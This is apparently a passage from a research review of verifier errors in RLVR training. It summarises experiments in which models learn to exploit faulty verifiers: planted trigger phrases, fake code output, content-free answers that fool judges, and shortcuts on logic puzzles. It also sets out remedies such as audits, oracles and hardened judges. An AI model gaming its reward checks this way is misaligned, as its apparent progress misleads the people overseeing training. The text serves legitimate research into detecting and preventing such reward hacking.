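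In all three explanations, the improvement comes from something the model could already do. A rise in accuracy on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from a noisy verifier. Gupta and Joshi recommend comparing each noisy verifier with a random reward and a reward that only checks the answer's format, on problems published after the model's training data ends.

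## What happens when a policy can learn to trigger a verifier's errors?

When a verifier's errors are random, *a* and *b* depend only on the verifier, but when the errors depend on the answer, *a* and *b* also depend on the model being trained. Suppose a verifier accepts every right answer, and also every wrong answer that contains a certain phrase. The false-positive rate *b* is then the share of the model's wrong answers that contain the phrase. If this is 2% before training, J is 0.98. But the phrase always earns the reward, so training makes it more common. Once 90% of wrong answers contain it, J is 0.10, even though the verifier is the same.

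A correction fitted before training no longer works. With *b* = 0.02, the surrogate reward is 1 for an accepted answer and −0.02 for a rejected one. Over wrong answers it used to average 0, and now it averages 0.90. Measuring *b* again makes things worse. With *b* = 0.90, the surrogate reward is 1 for an accepted answer and −9 for a rejected one. The average over wrong answers is 0 again, as it should be, but a wrong answer with the phrase still earns as much as a right one, and a wrong answer without it now earns −9. The correction depends only on the verdict, which is the same for a right answer and a wrong one with the phrase.

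### Planted errors in arithmetic

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, planted errors of this kind in an otherwise accurate verifier. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers. They trained two models for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO, using 64 new problems per step and four answers to each. The table shows the share of answers (in %) that were right on 500 new problems:

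| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer with a certain polite opening word | 64.3 | 54.3 |
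| Accepts any answer with a certain word linked to programming | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and false negatives mostly delayed learning, though in one case OLMo was still well behind when training ended. A model can learn to avoid false negatives. In an extreme test, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so *a* started close to 1. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, OLMo learned to trigger errors in the language detector, and both then got better at arithmetic.

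False positives that the model could trigger did more harm. When the verifier accepted answers that were roughly right, *b* rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. Almost every answer then earned the reward, so the advantages within each group were zero and learning stalled, which Egashira and colleagues call a plateau. Qwen's plateau reflects less improvement than it appears to, because the untrained model already gets 53.3% right when sampled less randomly.

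Accuracy collapsed with the programming word, as the models learned to write something that looked like code, followed by an invented output. The polite word hurt accuracy less because the models could put it in front of ordinary working.

The initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. In another test, the verifier accepted near misses only if they were too high, or only if they were too low. This halved the range of wrong answers it accepted, so *b* started lower, but the final accuracy was worse, especially for OLMo. This is probably because the model learns to overestimate or underestimate when the accepted range is one-sided.

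### Which triggers do damage

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between plateau and collapse with two properties of a trigger, both measured before training. One is how often the model's answers contain the trigger. The other is its conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would get from an accurate verifier. The conditional advantage is positive if those answers are right more often than the model's other answers to the same problems.

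They trained 51 copies of OLMo, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the results show the pattern, with a final score of about 0.9 for an accurate verifier:

| Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| 0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
| −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

Phrases that accompany right answers spread with them until the verifier accepts nearly everything and learning stops. Phrases that accompany wrong answers cause a collapse if they are common and fade away if they are rare.

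Gupta and Joshi summarise this as the conditional advantage times the initial frequency. Both factors matter, but their product does not rank the phrases by the damage they cause. In the table, the product ranges from 0.033 to −0.017, and the harmless phrase, at −0.008, lies between two harmful ones. Egashira and colleagues give no such formula and interpret the two factors together.

Initial frequency also matters in Rad and colleagues' bandit model, where training ends with whichever solution was most common at the start among the right ones and any wrong one that the verifier always accepts. If the model starts with 20% right answers and 5% answers with the trigger, it ends with right answers. If the shares are swapped, it ends with the trigger. Real training probably favours triggers more than this model does, because one phrase can earn the reward on every problem, while each problem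 needs its own right answer.

The trigger also has to be reliable. When the programming word worked only 80% of the time, accuracy no longer collapsed completely, and when it worked 50% of the time, the models did not exploit it. Using a trigger that works half the time earns an average reward of 0.5, compared with 1 for a right answer.

### Leaky tests that did little harm

Verifier errors can persist without giving the model a general trick to learn. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied verifier errors on MBPP, a set of short Python tasks with about three tests each. MBPP+ adds about 105 tests per task. Before training, 15.3% of the model's programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones.

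Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 tasks with GRPO, using the original tests as the reward in five runs and the extra tests in five others. Each run lasted 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the analysis of the main comparison before seeing the data. The original tests would count as harmless only if they reduced accuracy on new tasks by less than 1.5 points.

The original tests gave 8.37 points more reward during training. On 292 new tasks, scored with the extra tests, the models trained on the original tests were only 0.20 points behind. The upper 95% bound on this gap was 0.75 points, within the 1.5-point margin. But that margin was generous for such a short training run, because accuracy on the new tasks rose by only about 2 points in either set of runs. A loss of 1.5 points would have been most of that gain, and the upper bound is about a third of it.

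The 15.3% figure also overstates the amount of bad reward. Zhang checked all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests and found that only 48% were clearly wrong. Many of the others failed because the extra tests were faulty or used invalid inputs.

The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests rose only slightly during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last. Untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. On the task with the most lasting errors, all 55 wrong programs were different, so the model had not settled on one of them. Errors on one task could bring little reward on others, because a program that wrongly passes one task's three tests doesn't help solve the next task.

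The share also did not grow in 800-step runs with two other small models. For one of them, a Llama model, the test would probably have missed a rise of four points.

### Labels that repeat the model's own mistakes

A verifier that compares answers with a reference also makes persistent errors when the reference is wrong. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studied references that came from the model's own mistakes. Zhu and Kang started from a data set that *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) had used to argue that models can improve even with wrong labels. The labels were answers by Qwen2.5-Math-7B that a checker had marked wrong. Zhu and Kang removed 16.4% of the data because those "wrong" answers were actually right, leaving 12,769 problems.

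The same model was 8.5 to 10.0 points less accurate when trained on these labels than when trained on clean ones, depending on the benchmark. It did no better than when it was rewarded for any answer in the right format. With several attempts per problem, its solve rate was up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model's. Fewer wrong labels did less harm, with an average drop of 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong.

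The model's average reward during training was 149% higher on the wrong labels than on clean ones, as one would expect if repeating old mistakes is easier for a model than solving hard problems.

With 50% of the labels wrong, Zhu and Kang also tried Cai and colleagues' forward correction, giving it the true noise rate. Neither it nor four other GRPO variants consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and all five scored 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean labels.

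The average error rates combine two very different kinds of question. On half the questions the label is right, and J is 1. On the other half the label is wrong and the verifier rejects every right answer, so *a* is 1 and J is −*b*. If 30% of the model's wrong answers to these questions match the label, J is −0.3 and training pushes the model the wrong way. Averaged over all the questions, however, *a* is 0.5, *b* is 0.15 and J is 0.35, which suggests a verifier that only slows learning. The forward correction cannot reverse the push on the mislabelled questions, because its weights for accepted and rejected answers differ by 1 whatever *a* is.

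This reasoning does not explain why training on random numbers as labels lowered accuracy to between 6.7 and 27.8 points below the untrained model. The model hardly ever produces those numbers and J is close to 0, so the training should have done almost nothing. One possible cause is GRPO's normalisation. If one answer in a group of 16 matches its label by luck, its advantage is 3.87, so rare accidental matches lead to large updates.

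Human labelling errors did similar damage. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a data set for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 62% of them. Training on the corrected examples instead of the originals raised accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points across five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters. Models trained on the original examples with the forward correction were 5.1 to 16.3 points behind models trained on clean data.

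### How often real verifiers err

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, measured the errors of common rule-based checkers, and Gupta and Joshi collect figures for many other verifiers:

| Verifier | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Rule checkers, mathematics | 14% on average | Under 1% of accepted answers |
| Rule checkers, general science | 42% to 65% | – |
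| Original MBPP tests | – | 15.3% of accepted programs, about half of them truly wrong |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | – | A known wrong repair passes on 28.5% of sampled tasks after repeated attempts |
| Weak model judge, medical criteria | 6.8% | 10.3% |
| Weak model judge, science criteria | 4.4% | 19.8% |

Only the two rows for model judges give *b*. For rule checkers and MBPP, the last column is a share of accepted answers, and that share also depends on how often the model is right. The SWE-bench figure comes from a deliberate search for errors.

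Rule checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, and model judges by accepting wrong ones, but there are exceptions. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a rule checker for logic puzzles that tests whether an answer labels the examples correctly. Models are supposed to find the general rule, but those trained with RLVR learned to skip that step. Model judges can also do far worse on unusual input than on ordinary answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a test in which short generic text containing no answer fooled Llama-3-70B 80.6% of the time and OpenAI's o1 6.0% of the time.

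The rates also change with the model that writes the answers. Huang and colleagues found that rule checkers rejected more correct answers from stronger models. Gupta and Joshi reported that *b* rose from 32% to 83% with stronger answering models when the verifier had no reference answers. Neither result comes from following one model through training.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows models through training on tasks where a judge checks each answer against a list of criteria. A panel of stronger models reviewed the criteria that the judge newly marked as met. With a weak judge, the share that the panel found to be wrongly marked rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend. The rise with the weak judge could come partly from the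 models running out of real improvements to make, but the lack of a similar rise with the strong judge suggests that the models were learning to exploit the weak one.

Exploitation can take a while to appear. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) planted eight biases in a judge and found that training exploited six of them, after between 68 and 478 steps. A short trial run could have missed some of these.

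### Remedies tested during training

The obvious remedy is a better verifier, but accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor guide to which verifier is better. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with a rule checker and a small language model that rechecked rejected answers. Adding the language model raised average accuracy from 55.0% to 57.3% and made training take 25.7% longer.

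They then fine-tuned the small model to judge answers, which made it more accurate on the fixed set. With this judge, the best accuracy was only 55.6%. After about 450 steps, the reward rose sharply while the true quality of the answers, as judged by GPT-4o, fell. The policy had learned to give answers with no mathematical content. A judge that gives its verdict without first writing out its reasoning did not have this problem, and its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's.

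The benefit also depends on the kind of answer. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) found little difference between rule-based and model-based verifiers when the answers were mostly numbers, but a large difference when the answers were complex expressions.

Developers can also train a judge to resist known triggers. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which this cut the average number of false positives during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses. A new search still found triggers that fooled the improved judges 8.75% to 31% of the time. For the logic puzzles, *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* reports that a stricter check eliminated the shortcut. The check rewrites each puzzle in an equivalent form and requires the model's rule to work there too, but few tasks allow this.

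Auditing the labels or tests fixes errors at their source. It is the only remedy that worked in Zhu and Kang's experiments, and it can take little work if the errors are concentrated. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and counted how many passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Across tasks, this count correlated at 0.80 with the wrong rewards later given, and fixing the tests for the worst 18 of the 250 tasks would remove about half of those rewards. In that experiment, though, better tests mainly made the training reward more accurate and hardly improved the model.

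Another option is to use a trusted verifier, or oracle, occasionally. Egashira and colleagues used the oracle once every ten steps and the faulty verifier otherwise. Training that would have plateaued was then only delayed. The models usually kept the trigger in all their answers, so the faulty verifier accepted everything and had no effect on the updates. The models were therefore learning only from the oracle, on a tenth of the steps. To prevent a collapse, the oracle had to supply the reward every second step, which reduces oracle use much less.

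*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses trusted checks to correct the policy update. This reduced exploitation of the verifier's errors and raised correctness in contextual bandits, a setting very different from training a large language model.

### How far the evidence reaches

Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that train a model, 44 use one from the Qwen family. Most of the tasks are mathematical, and few of the models have more than 32 billion parameters. The reliance on Qwen matters because model families react differently. In one experiment, researchers first trained six models on a set of examples, 1.2% of which showed cheating. Two of the six, both Qwen models, then learned to cheat during RL, while a Llama model of similar size hardly did. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, recommend testing several model families where feasible.

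The experiments that most clearly distinguish delay from collapse also use the most artificial errors. Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern with a 32-billion-parameter model and in repeated runs, but always on arithmetic and with errors they planted. Only seven of the surveyed studies test a defence against exploitable false positives during training, each on one task or a few models.

Results from small models may also understate the risk. Before fine-tuning, the judge that Huang and colleagues used accepted many nonsense answers when they tested it directly, yet the model they trained never exploited this. They suspect the model was too weak to find the flaw, and a stronger one might have found it.
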